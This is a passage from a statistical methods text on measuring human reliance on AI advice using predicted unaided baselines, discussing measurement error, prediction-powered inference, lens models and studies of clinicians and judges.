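The analyst can estimate *a* from unaided decisions that were not used to fit the model. But dividing by 0.55 makes any error in *p̂* 1.8 times as large, and an error in *a* also changes the result. If the analyst estimated *a* as 75%, the corrected baseline would be 72% and the switching rate −7%. Such corrections generally have this drawback. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* explains that the bias from a well-understood measurement error can be removed,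 but the corrected estimate is more variable than one from error-free data.

The correction also assumes that the model is equally accurate about agreements and disagreements. If it correctly predicts a share *a* of the agreements and *b* of the disagreements, the formula becomes *p* = (*p̂* − (1 − *b*)) / (*a* + *b* − 1). No correction is possible when the denominator is zero. For example, if a clinician has a 60% chance of matching the AI on every scan and the analyst predicts a match each time, the predictions are right about all of the agreements and none of the disagreements, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

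#### Why probabilities avoid the problem

The analyst can avoid this correction by using probabilities instead of definite predictions. If the AI can be run on the old unaided cases, the analyst can measure how often the person's choice matched the AI's answer when the model predicted a match and when it predicted a mismatch. In the illustration, these rates are 217/244, or 89%, and 63/156, or 40%. Applying them to 400 new cases of the same kind gives 244 × 0.89 + 156 × 0.40 = 280 expected matches, the correct number. The analyst still doesn't know which predictions are wrong, but the rates account for how many are.

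The probabilities have to be probabilities of *agreeing with the AI*, however. The model is right 89% of the time when its prediction matches the AI's answer but only 60% of the time when it doesn't, because the AI's answer is itself evidence about what this person would choose. Replacing every certain prediction with the model's overall success rate of 77.5% ignores this difference. It would give 244 × 0.775 + 156 × 0.225 = 224 expected matches, a baseline of 56% and a switching rate of 32% for someone who never switches. Making the predictions of Ma and colleagues' trees less extreme in this way would improve their log loss but could leave the baseline badly wrong.

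Probabilities can also be used in the wrong formula. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, studied a similar problem in lending. American credit card and car loan companies are not allowed to ask applicants their race, so regulators have predicted it from surnames and addresses to check for discrimination. Assigning each applicant to the most likely race can exaggerate the gap between groups. In one example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70% belong to the advantaged group, and nobody in a poor one, where 30% do. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group. But if the analyst assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group, the rates appear to be 100% and 0%.

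Chen and colleagues propose weighting each applicant by the probability of belonging to a group instead. They prove that this is unbiased if, among applicants with the same predictors, the outcome is unrelated to the true group. Otherwise, the estimated average for a group is off by

−(average covariance between membership and outcome, given the predictors) / (the group's share of the population).

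On some 17 million real mortgage applications, assigning people to groups overstated the gaps in approval, while weighting understated them.

An analyst of reliance should use the probability that each case was open only to calculate *p*, then subtract *p* from *A* as usual. The analogous method would instead weight each case by that probability and calculate the share of matches. But here the "group" (the open cases) and the "outcome" (a match with the AI) are strongly related, since someone who would have agreed anyway normally keeps that answer. For the person who ignores the AI, this method would give 217 matches a weight of 0.11 and 63 matches a weight of 0.60, for a weighted total of 61.6. Dividing by the 120 expected open cases gives a switching rate of 51%, which is worse than the 40% from counting predictions.

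### One baseline for right and wrong advice

Researchers often want to know whether people follow the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong. Measuring this requires a separate baseline for each case, because a competent person's own choice is more likely to match the AI's answer when that answer is correct, even if they never see it.

In this example, the AI is right in 80% of cases. Working alone, the person would give the AI's answer in 80% of the cases where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. When they would have chosen a different answer, they switch to the AI's half the time, whether it is right or wrong, so they show no skill in telling good advice from bad.

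| | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have agreed anyway | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Agreement with advice shown | 90% | 65% | 85% |
| True switching rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Estimate with a 70% baseline for both | 67% | −17% | 50% |

The pooled baseline makes the person seem to follow good advice and react against bad advice. It is 10 points too low in four fifths of the cases and 40 points too high in the rest. These errors cancel out exactly in the overall average, so checking that average would not reveal them.

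The negative rate might make an analyst suspicious, but a better model would produce a more believable error. Suppose it captures half of the true difference and predicts baselines of 75% and 50%. The estimated switching rates are then 60% and 30%, which would plausibly describe a careful professional. People may behave this way to some extent, as Berger and colleagues found, but they used people's actual unaided answers to each case instead of a pooled baseline.

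Person models tend to understate this difference because they cannot include whether the AI is right, which nobody knows at the time. In *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) simulated a prediction that leaves out the variable the analyst later uses for a comparison. The outcome was the sum of ten independent variables plus noise, so raising the first variable by 1 raised the outcome by 1. When they predicted the outcome from the other nine variables, the predictions fitted well overall but had almost no relationship with the first.

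High accuracy within a group doesn't guarantee a good estimate for that group either. Salerno and colleagues also estimated voter turnout by race in Florida, using surnames to predict race. For the category "other race", the predictions were 96% accurate, but the turnout estimate was 1.7 percentage points too low. For Black voters, the predictions were 88% accurate, and the estimate was only 0.1 points too low. The predictions were hardly better than chance at identifying who belonged to "other race", and their accuracy was probably high only because so few people belong to it.

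Researchers can correct this error by running the AI on old unaided cases in which the right answer later became known. They can then compare the person's choices with the model's predictions of those choices, separately for right and wrong advice. Cases in which the AI was wrong may be scarce. In this example, it would be wrong in about 20 of 100 old cases, so the estimate of the 30% agreement rate would have a standard error of 10 points. If the estimate were off by that much, the baseline would be 20% or 40% and the switching rate would be 56% or 42%, which is far closer to the truth than −17%.

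For the same reason, an analyst needs separate baselines when comparing confident with hesitant advice, or recommendations for cash bail with recommendations for release, even if there is no right answer to look up.

### Estimates on a scale

Some decisions are numbers, such as a patient's risk or the length of a prison sentence. Reliance is then a matter of degree, and researchers usually measure it by the *weight on advice*, which is how far the person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the full distance. If a doctor first estimates a risk of 40%, sees that the AI estimates 60%, and settles on 46%, the weight is 6/20, or 0.3.

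Averaging this ratio over cases works badly when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the denominator is then near zero. Rebholz (2023), in a conference poster with Marco Biella and Mandy Hütter, uses a regression instead:

final estimate = *w* × advice + (1 − *w*) × first estimate + noise.

The weight *w* is an overall average plus one adjustment for the person and another for the case, so it can vary across people and cases like a slope in a hierarchical model. It can also depend on the source of the advice. When Rebholz and his co-authors reanalysed an earlier experiment this way, laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while experts treated the two alike and gave less weight to advice in general. Schreiner (2024) uses the same kind of weights in *Time for an update* to study how scientific evidence changes people's beliefs.

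A simpler version uses a single *w* for everyone, chosen to best fit all the final estimates. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that this amounts to averaging the ratios, each weighted by the squared distance between the advice and the first estimate, so cases with a tiny distance hardly count.

These methods all require a recorded first estimate. With concurrent advice, the analyst would have to predict that estimate, and the result would depend on which of two kinds of error the prediction contains.

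#### When the prediction is the true estimate plus noise

Suppose, again for illustration, that the true weight is 0.3. Across cases, the distance from the true first estimate to the advice averages zero and has a variance of 100. The predicted first estimate equals the true one plus independent noise with a variance of 50. Call the distance *G* and the noise *e*. The person moves by 0.3*G*, but the analyst measures everything from the wrong starting point:

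apparent distance = *G* − *e*, apparent movement = 0.3*G* − *e*.

The best-fitting weight is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the apparent distance:

estimated *w* = (0.3 × 100 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 0.53.

If the prediction is 5 too low, it adds 5 to both the apparent distance and the apparent movement, as if the person had moved the full extra 5 towards the advice. If it is 5 too high, it subtracts 5 from both. These errors therefore pull the estimate towards 1. Someone who ignores the AI would get a weight of 50/150, or 0.33.

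Statisticians call this *classical* measurement error and usually associate it with estimates that are too close to zero. Here, the measured weight the person gives to their own estimate, 1 − *w*, falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × 100/150 = 0.47. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) gives the general factor by which the estimate shrinks, which is the variance of the true quantity divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. In its simulations, more data barely reduced the error. With a true slope of −2 and little noise, the typical error was 0.18 with 5,000 documents and 0.17 with 50,000.

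#### When the true estimate scatters around the prediction

Now suppose that the prediction is calibrated, and the true first estimate equals the prediction plus some scatter *u* that is unrelated to both the prediction and the advice. Then

final estimate = *w* × advice + (1 − *w*) × prediction + (1 − *w*)*u*.

The last term makes the final estimates harder to predict, so the estimated weight is less precise. But the term is uncorrelated with the advice and the prediction, so the regression still gives a weight of 0.3 on average.

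This is *Berkson* error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950. *Berkson Error* (Arslan, 2026) compares classical and Berkson error in simulations with a true slope of 0.8. The average estimate was 0.54 with classical error and 0.80 with Berkson error. *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology* (Freedman, 2021) states that values from prediction equations generally have Berkson error. An example is an equation that predicts a person's resting energy use from their age, sex and weight.

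A well-fitted person model should therefore produce mostly Berkson error. Predictions from an overfitted model contain added noise, and so do single answers from a language model that imitates the person. The analyst can check for this noise by plotting old unaided estimates that were not used for fitting against the predictions, which should give a slope of 1. In the classical example, if the true first estimates also had a variance of 100, the slope would be 100/150, or 0.67, because the predictions vary too much. Moving each prediction a third of the way toward the average would then calibrate it.

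This is still not enough if the person's estimates are correlated with the AI's, as they will be whenever both are at all accurate. Arslan simulated an outcome that depended on two correlated quantities, with true slopes of 0.6 and 0.4. The average estimated slopes were 0.67 and 0.53 when he predicted each quantity from its own indicator alone, and 0.60 and 0.40 when he used both indicators for both predictions. The equivalent here is to run the AI on the old cases and add its estimates to the person model's inputs. This does not contaminate the baseline, because the person never saw those estimates.

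For yes-or-no decisions, the difference between predicting definite answers and predicting probabilities parallels the difference between classical and Berkson error. The 77.5% model's definite answers differed at random from the true choices, which resembles classical error. Calibrated probabilities resemble Berkson error because the true choices scatter around the predictions.

#### Where calibrated predictions still mislead

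According to Freedman, Berkson error can cause bias. It is harmless when the predicted quantity is used to help explain something else, but it can make differences too small when analysts compare the predicted quantity itself between groups. In a study of diet, predicted potassium intake differed by only 66 mg per 1,000 kcal between people with a high-school education and those with a postgraduate one, whereas the difference was 220 mg when measured without bias. The pooled baseline for right and wrong advice is an extreme example, since it removes the difference altogether.

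Calculating a separate weight for each case also causes problems. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports one summary that drops cases where the advice is within 5 units of the first estimate and limits every remaining weight to between 0 and 1. This is a reasonable way to handle extreme values when the first estimates are on record. But suppose someone ignores the AI, the advice is always 10 above the predicted first estimate, and the actual first estimate is equally often 5 above or 5 below the prediction. The weights are then 0.5 and −0.5, which correctly average zero. Limiting them to between 0 and 1 changes the −0.5 to 0 and raises the average to 0.25.

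The regression itself can go wrong if the weight people give to advice depends on its distance from their first estimate. Rebholz and his co-authors found that people gave the most weight to advice at moderate distances. The final estimate is then a curved function of the first one, and inserting an average prediction into a curve does not generally give the average result. *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration* tested this kind of substitution on simulated radiation and cancer data with a curved relationship between dose and risk. With large Berkson errors in the doses, the estimated risk at the higher of two doses was off by about 60%. A better approach is to draw many possible first estimates from around each prediction and fit the curve to them jointly with the final estimates.

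#### Using two noisy predictions

If the noise is classical and its variance is unknown, a second prediction can help. Canen and Enamorado split a collection of documents in two, pair each document in one half with the most similar one in the other, and make a prediction for both. If the errors are independent, the two predictions are correlated only because the documents are similar. Dividing the second prediction's covariance with the outcome by its covariance with the first prediction then gives the true slope. When they applied this method to a study of speeches in the German parliament, most of the estimated effects grew by 50% to 100%.

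An analyst could adapt the idea by fitting two person models to separate halves of someone's record. In the illustration, with every estimate measured as its difference from the advice, the second predicted estimate has a covariance of 70 (0.7 × 100) with the final estimate and 100 with the first predicted estimate. The ratio of these covariances is 0.7, the correct weight on the person's own estimate, because independent noise affects neither covariance.

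But two models that use the same facts will also miss the same things. When Canen and Enamorado gave all the documents in a simulation a common error, the method's typical error was 0.92, only slightly better than the 1.01 from ignoring the problem. Splitting the record corrects for noise from having few decisions, but not for errors the models share.

### Carrying the baseline's uncertainty into the interval

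A predicted baseline is uncertain even when it is unbiased, and treating it as a known number makes the interval for reliance too narrow. For small errors, the switching rate changes by 1/(1 − *p*) times any error in *A*, and by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*) times any error in *p*, in the opposite direction. If the two errors are independent, the standard error (SE) of the switching rate is

SE(*s*) = √[SE(*A*)² + (1 − *s*)² × SE(*p*)²] / (1 − *p*).

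The clinician in the earlier example has an agreement rate of 80% and a baseline of 60%. If the baseline were estimated from 100 old decisions on similar cases, its standard error would be about 5 points.

| Cases decided with AI | 95% interval, baseline treated as known | 95% interval, baseline's uncertainty included |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36% to 64% | 32% to 68% |
| 2,000 | 46% to 54% | 37% to 63% |
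| Unlimited | 50% exactly | 38% to 62% |

With 2,000 aided cases, ignoring the baseline's uncertainty makes the interval look three times as precise as it is. Collecting more aided cases would hardly narrow the correct interval, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from having too few past decisions.

The formula is approximate, especially when *p* is close to 1 and the errors become lopsided. A *bootstrap* handles this better. The analyst draws a random sample of the old decisions, with replacement and of the same size as the original, refits the whole person model to it, and predicts the baseline again. The analyst then resamples the aided cases in the same way to get a new agreement rate, and combines it with the new baseline to calculate a switching rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the switching rates form the interval.

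Refitting the prediction model is essential. Salerno and colleagues explain that analyses which treat predictions as data leave out both the scatter of real outcomes around the predictions and the uncertainty in the model. Resampling only the aided cases would include the scatter, because the final decisions already reflect the person's inconsistency, but would miss the uncertainty in the model. An error in the model also affects many cases in the same direction, so adding cases does not average it out.

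The resampling has to keep related decisions together. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* bases its intervals on 20,000 random samples of participants, keeping all of each participant's rounds together because one person's answers resemble each other. For the French custody rulings, the analyst would draw whole families so that siblings do not count as independent evidence. With a hierarchical model, the fitting software can usually supply thousands of plausible versions of the model directly, and the analyst can calculate a baseline from each.

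#### Checking some new cases without AI

None of these intervals allow for a model that is consistently wrong about the new cases. To correct for that, the analyst needs some unaided choices on those cases, for instance by turning the AI off for a random sample of them. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines such a sample with predictions for everything else:

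corrected *p* = average prediction for all new cases + average of (actual match − predicted chance of a match) in the unaided sample.

Suppose there are 1,000 new cases and the average predicted chance of matching the AI is 50%. The person decides a random 100 of them without seeing the advice. The predictions imply 50 matches among those, but there are 58, so the corrected baseline is 58%. If the agreement rate on the advised cases is 80%, the switching rate is 52%, compared with 60% using the uncorrected baseline.

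The analyst could ignore the person model and use the 58 matches out of 100, which would have a standard error of about 5 points. Informative predictions reduce that error. For example, if the model correctly gives most cases either a 90% or a 10% chance of a match, the standard error of the corrected baseline falls to a little over 3 points, because the 100 unaided cases are then needed only to estimate the model's average error. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the method remains valid however poor the predictions are, although bad ones don't add precision.

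An older alternative, *post-prediction inference*, uses the small sample to estimate how observed outcomes relate to predicted ones, then applies that relationship to the rest of the data. The original version could give biased results when the predictions misrepresented how the outcome depended on other variables. *A Moment-Based Generalization to Post-Prediction Inference* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to give unbiased estimates under standard conditions.

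For prediction-powered inference, as for a calibration test, the analyst must fit the model without the 100 unaided cases, or the interval will be too narrow. An analyst who needs those cases for fitting can divide them into five groups of 20, fit the model five times with a different group left out each time, and measure each fit's errors only on the group left out.

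## Inconsistency and private knowledge that the model leaves out

Turning the AI off for some new cases shows how inaccurate a person model is, but not why. Suppose a model predicts 80% of a clinician's unaided choices. Some of the other 20% may come from *inconsistency*, meaning the clinician would decide the same case differently on another day. Some may come from *private knowledge*, which is information the clinician uses that isn't in the model's data. The model may also combine the recorded facts badly, which a better method or more data can fix. Inconsistency does little harm to an estimate of how much the clinician relies on the AI, but private knowledge can make a clinician who ignores the AI appear to follow it.

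### How predictable an inconsistent person can be

Suppose a clinician makes yes-or-no decisions by a fixed rule, but slips at random in a share *e* of cases and gives the opposite answer. Two decisions on the same case agree if the clinician slips both times or neither time, so the share of choices the clinician repeats is

*r* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*².

A model that knew the rule perfectly would be right whenever the clinician did not slip. Its accuracy would be

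1 − *e* = (1 + √(2*r* − 1)) / 2.

If the clinician repeats 85% of choices, *e* is about 8%, and no model can predict more than about 92% of them.

The ceiling is lower if the inconsistency is concentrated in borderline cases. A clinician who always decides 70 of 100 scans the same way, and is equally likely to decide either way on the other 30, also repeats 85% of choices. But the best possible model would predict only 70 + 15 = 85 of those decisions correctly. Other mixtures of easy and hard cases fall between these extremes, so a repeat rate of 85% implies a ceiling between 85% and 92%.

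Measured repeat rates are often in this range. When radiologists read the same 100 mammograms twice, they gave the same verdict on cancer both times in 75% to 93% of cases, depending on the radiologist. By the same reasoning, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is 75% to 85% for the least consistent of them and 93% to 96% for the most consistent. Radiologists in Vermont who rated the density of the same woman's breasts 3 to 24 months apart gave the same rating 77% of the time. But they chose among four categories, and some women's breast density may have changed between readings.

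Repeat readings of the same scan help separate inconsistency from private knowledge, because the clinician sees the same things both times. If the clinician repeats 85% of choices and the model predicts 80%, a perfect model would do 5 to 12 points better, and inconsistency cannot explain that part of the model's error. This comparison requires an accurate repeat rate, which is hard to get. Clinicians who remember a case will seem more consistent than they are, but if many months pass between readings, the way they make decisions may change.

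Purely random slips do not bias a baseline built from calibrated probabilities. They only make the estimate less precise.

### The lens model

Psychologists have a standard method for analysing the gap between people and models of them, provided the right answers are known. Egon Brunswik proposed the *lens model*, and Kenneth Hammond and others developed it. The analyst fits two regressions to the same recorded facts, one to predict the truth and the other to predict the person's judgements. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gives the resulting equation as

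accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

Accuracy here is the correlation between the person's judgements and the truth. The other terms are also correlations:

- *R*ₑ measures how well the recorded facts predict the truth.
- *R*ₛ measures how well the same facts predict the person's judgements.
- *G*, or policy matching, compares the two regressions' predictions. It is high if the person weighs the facts much as the best rule would.
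- *C*, or unmodelled knowledge, compares what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the person tends to depart from their usual rule in the direction of the truth.

*R*ₛ is often treated as a measure of consistency, but private knowledge lowers it too. Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, asked 97 nurses and student nurses whether patients were at risk of deteriorating. The nurses knew each patient's blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. The researchers left consciousness out of the regressions because they could not separate the effects of all five facts with only 20 different patients. A nurse who always reacted to a patient's drowsiness could therefore look inconsistent, except to the extent that the other four facts predicted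 the drowsiness.

*C* does not fully solve this problem, because it detects only private knowledge that is related to the truth. A judge who consistently treats well-dressed defendants more leniently will have a low *R*ₛ, and if clothing is unrelated to risk, *C* will be close to zero. An erratic judge could have the same *R*ₛ and *C*. Repeated cases would distinguish the two judges, and Yang and colleagues included five for this purpose.

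In one study, nurses judged the same patients on paper and then, about a week later, as simulated by a computerised mannequin that breathed and spoke. With the mannequin, their accuracy and policy matching were lower, but their consistency on repeated patients was similar. They seem to have applied a different rule to the mannequin, about as consistently as they had applied their rule on paper. A person model fitted to paper cases may therefore predict bedside decisions badly, even for a very consistent nurse.

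### Models that outperform the people they imitate

Goldberg used the lens equation to ask when a model of a person will be more accurate than the person. The model is a regression, which always gives the same answer to the same facts, so it makes none of the person's random slips, but it also loses any valid judgement it doesn't capture. Replacing the person with the model sets *R*ₛ to 1 and removes the term with *C*, which leaves an accuracy of *G* × *R*ₑ.

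To find out which effect is larger, Goldberg reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists. Each had judged how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists saw only the patient's profile on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings, using 11 scores from the profile but not the patients' actual diagnoses.

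The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical model's predictions at 0.31. Most models were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were based on, even for patients whose ratings Goldberg had not used to fit the model.

| Patients used to fit each model | Patients used for the comparison | Models more accurate than their psychologist |
|---|---|---|
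| 861 | The same 861 | 86% |
| 430 | 431 others | 86% |
| 123 | 738 others | 79% |
| 86 | 775 others | 72% |

For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ 0.46, *R*ₛ 0.77 and *C* 0.08. Making the judgements perfectly regular adds 0.68 × 0.46 × (1 − 0.77), or about 0.07, to the correlation. Losing the knowledge that the model leaves out subtracts 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or nearly 0.05. The model's advantage is therefore the small difference between two larger effects, and the model may not do better in every group. In one group of 181 patients, the typical psychologist scored 0.20 and the typical model 0.13.

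Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. The averages correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a regression fitted to the averages did slightly worse, at 0.33. This is consistent with the explanation that models outperform the people they are fitted to by removing inconsistency, since averaging 29 people's ratings had already removed most of it.

Another explanation is that almost any sensible linear rule does well at such tasks. Dawes (1972) argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even linear models with random weights outperform human judges, provided each fact counts in the right direction. If so, a model can beat a person without having learned how that person decides.

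#### The predicted judge

The psychologists had no private facts because everyone worked from the same profile, whereas judges see the defendant in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a machine-learning model to predict whether judges would release or jail each defendant before trial from the recorded facts, without information about what released defendants later did. They then asked whether this "predicted judge" made better decisions than the real judges.

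That is hard to check, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues started with defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, whose later behaviour was on record. They simulated jailing some of these defendants, starting with those the model predicted judges were most likely to jail, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, so the stricter groups had similar defendants. "Crime" here means failing to appear in court, the only risk that New York judges are supposed to consider.

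| Judges, compared with the most lenient fifth | Increase in jailing (points) | Reduction in crime, real judges | Reduction in crime, predicted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 13.4% |
| Middle fifth | 9.6 | 13.7% | 18.8% |
| Fourth fifth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 25.4% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The predicted judge might have done better because it combined many judges' opinions, as Goldberg's averages did. So Kleinberg and colleagues trained separate models on single judges with at least 5,000 cases, and these also outperformed real judges. They concluded that whatever makes judges depart from the predictions, such as their mood or the defendant's appearance, is mostly noise.

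The kind of noise matters when measuring reliance. Variation due to mood is inconsistency, but a reaction to someone's appearance is private knowledge, even if it predicts nothing. That reaction would still not bias the estimate of reliance if the AI's recommendation were unrelated to appearance.

#### Why the model's answers flatter the unaided person

A model that is right more often than the person it predicts makes the benefit of AI look too small, as happened with the digital twin that outperformed its doctor. Suppose a clinician's rule gives the right answer on 80 of 100 scans, but the clinician departs from it at random 10% of the time. Working alone, the clinician is right on 72 of those 80 scans and, by chance, on 2 of the other 20, or 74 in total. A model that has learned the rule and always gives the most likely answer is right on 80.

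Now suppose an AI that is always right gives advice, and the clinician switches to its answer in half of the cases where their own would have been wrong. The clinician is then right on 87 scans. The true benefit is 13 scans, but comparing with the model's answers gives only 7, so the estimated switching rate is 7/20, or 35%, instead of 50%.

Using probabilities removes this error and gives the correct total of 74, but only because the slips are random. If the clinician tends to depart from the rule when the rule is wrong, 74 is too low, and the AI gets credit for the clinician's own knowledge.

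### Evidence that experts know more than the record

Judges may have useful private knowledge despite the predicted judge's success. Someone with such knowledge can still be less accurate than a model if they use it badly or make too many random errors. Comparing accuracy doesn't separate these effects, so Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) designed a direct test for private knowledge in *Auditing for Human Expertise*.

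They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood tests, but leaves out others that a doctor might ask about, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. The test has three steps:

1. Pair patients who are identical, or as similar as possible, on the nine facts.
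2. Swap the two admission decisions within each pair with a probability of one half, and repeat this for all pairs 1,000 times.
3. Compare the number of errors in the real decisions with the number in each swapped version.

If doctors know nothing relevant beyond the nine facts, their real decisions should look like the swapped versions. If the real decisions consistently contained fewer errors than the swapped versions, that would mean doctors can tell apart patients whom no rule based on those facts could distinguish.

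Most pairs are uninformative, because swapping the two decisions changes nothing if both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. Among 1,000 pairs with identical facts, a swap would have changed the number of errors in only 44. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need admission and sent the other one home, compared with about 22 if they had been guessing.

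The same doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% went on to need urgent treatment, die or return to hospital within 30 days. Their decisions were right 55% of the time, whereas admitting only patients with a risk score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. The doctors' low accuracy partly reflects caution, since they missed about 1% of the patients who needed admission, while the rule would have missed 27%.

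The result has two limits. First, Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that affect the outcome. Admitting a patient makes urgent treatment in hospital easier, which could make some admissions look more justified than they were, although a different specialist usually chose the treatment. Second, "private" knowledge here means anything outside the nine facts, so a person model that used the full medical record might include some of what the doctors knew.

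Identical pairs are also rare when the data include images. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead look for groups of patients in which no model of a chosen type predicts the outcome much better than a single forecast for the whole group. If doctors' judgements still predict the outcome within such a group, they add something that those models miss. On a chest X-ray task, human judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients.

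#### Testing for agreement instead of accuracy

An analyst studying reliance on AI can adapt the 2023 test by replacing the patient's outcome with the AI's answer. The analyst runs the AI on past cases that the clinician decided without it, then pairs cases that are identical on every fact in the person model. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the AI gives the two cases different answers and the clinician also decided them differently. If the person model's facts account for any connection between the answers and the decisions, the decisions should match the answers in about 50 pairs and be reversed in the rest. If they match in 80, the clinician and the AI both used information that the person model lacks.

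The clinician never saw the AI's answers to these cases, so the matches cannot be due to reliance on the AI. But if the baseline omits the shared information, such matches would count as reliance once the hospital introduced the AI.

### When the AI shares the private knowledge

This is a serious danger in medical imaging, where the AI and the doctor usually look at the same scan while the person model may have only the patient's chart. For numerical judgements, such as an estimated risk, it is possible to work out the size of the error. Let *m* be the model's prediction of the doctor's unaided estimate, and *u* the doctor's departure from it, so that the unaided estimate is *m* + *u*. The AI's advice is *c*, and the doctor gives it a weight of *w*:

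final estimate = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × (*m* + *u*).

Subtracting *m* from both sides gives

final estimate − *m* = *w* × (*c* − *m*) + (1 − *w*) × *u*.

The analyst observes *m*, *c* and the final estimate, but not *u*. As with the noisy predictions, the estimated weight is the covariance of the apparent movement, final estimate − *m*, and the apparent distance, *c* − *m*, divided by the variance of the distance. If the model is calibrated, *u* is unrelated to *m*, so this gives

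estimated weight = *w* + (1 − *w*) × Cov(*u*, *c*) / Var(*c* − *m*).

Suppose the scan moves the doctor's and the AI's estimates up or down together, so that *u* and *c* have a covariance of 30, and *c* − *m* has a variance of 150. A doctor who ignores the AI has a true weight of zero but an estimated weight of 30/150, or 0.2. A doctor whose true weight is 0.3 has an estimated weight of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. As with a baseline that is too low, the error is largest for people who rely on the AI least.

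As with the clinician who never switched, a calibration test would not reveal this, and more cases would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong number.

The doctor's and the AI's estimates can be related in this way even if they come from different sources. A doctor might learn from talking to a patient that the bleeding is severe, while the AI infers it from a blood test that the person model omits. Both then raise their estimates because the patient is very ill, and this becomes more likely the more accurate they are.

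The covariance can also be negative. Suppose an AI treats a defendant's youth as a sign of risk, a judge treats it as a reason for leniency, and the person model leaves out age. The judge's departures from the model then tend to be in the opposite direction to the AI's. With a covariance of −30, someone with a true weight of 0.3 would appear to have a weight of 0.16.

#### The same error in yes-or-no decisions

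For two-way choices, the usual calculation of *p* treats the person's choice and the AI's answer as unrelated among cases with the same recorded facts. If they are related, the true agreement rate without advice is

*p* = predicted *p* + 2 × average Cov(choice, AI's answer),

where each choice and answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the covariance is again among cases with the same facts. The factor of 2 appears because a tendency to say yes together implies an equal tendency to say no together.

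Even a weak relationship can make someone who ignores the AI appear to switch. If the average covariance is 0.03 and the predicted *p* is 60%, the true *p* is 66%, and that person's estimated switching rate is 6/40, or 15%.

#### Removing or limiting the error

Private knowledge is harmless if the facts in the person model completely determine the AI's advice and the model uses them correctly. For example, a bail score calculated from age and criminal record is the same for all defendants with the same age and record. A judge may notice other things in court that change the decision, but among those defendants, they can't be related to the score.

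With scans, adding the AI's answers on old cases to the person model's inputs, as before, gives much the same protection. In the example, a regression on the old cases would show that the doctor's departures from the chart-based prediction were, on average, a fifth as large as the AI's, so the new prediction would be *m* + 0.2 × (*c* − *m*). The rest of the doctor's departure is unrelated to the advice, and a doctor who ignores the AI is estimated to give its advice zero weight.

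This requires the hospital to have kept the old scans, and the AI to be the same version that later gave the advice. If neither is possible, the analyst can at least report how the answer depends on the missing quantity. Writing *k* for Cov(*u*, *c*) / Var(*c* − *m*), the true weight is (estimate − *k*) / (1 − *k*). For an estimated weight of 0.44, the possibilities include:

| Assumed *k* | Implied true weight |
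|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0 |

Repeat readings can narrow this range, because only the part of *u* that the doctor would repeat can be related to the advice. Suppose *u* has a variance of 50, and the difference between a doctor's two unaided readings of the same cases has a variance of 40. Random slips have half that variance, 20, which leaves 30 for the repeatable part. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the covariance with the advice is at most √(30 × 150), or 67, and *k* is at most 0.45. This doesn't rule out that the doctor ignored the AI. If a more erratic doctor's slips have a variance of 45, the repeatable part has a variance of only 5. *k* is then at most 0.18, and an estimated weight of 0.44 implies a true weight of at least 0.31. The erratic doctor is harder to predict, but this error can distort the estimate of their reliance less.

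## When old records stop describing the person

Even a good model of a clinician's old decisions describes the clinician as they were when they made them. They may now be a few years older, work under different rules and have new habits, some of them picked up from the AI. If the AI has changed their habits, "without AI" can mean either without its advice on this decision or without ever having used it.

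### Switched off, or never introduced

"What a person would have decided without AI" can mean what they would decide today if someone switched the AI off, or what they would decide today if they had never had it. The answers differ if using the AI has changed the person.

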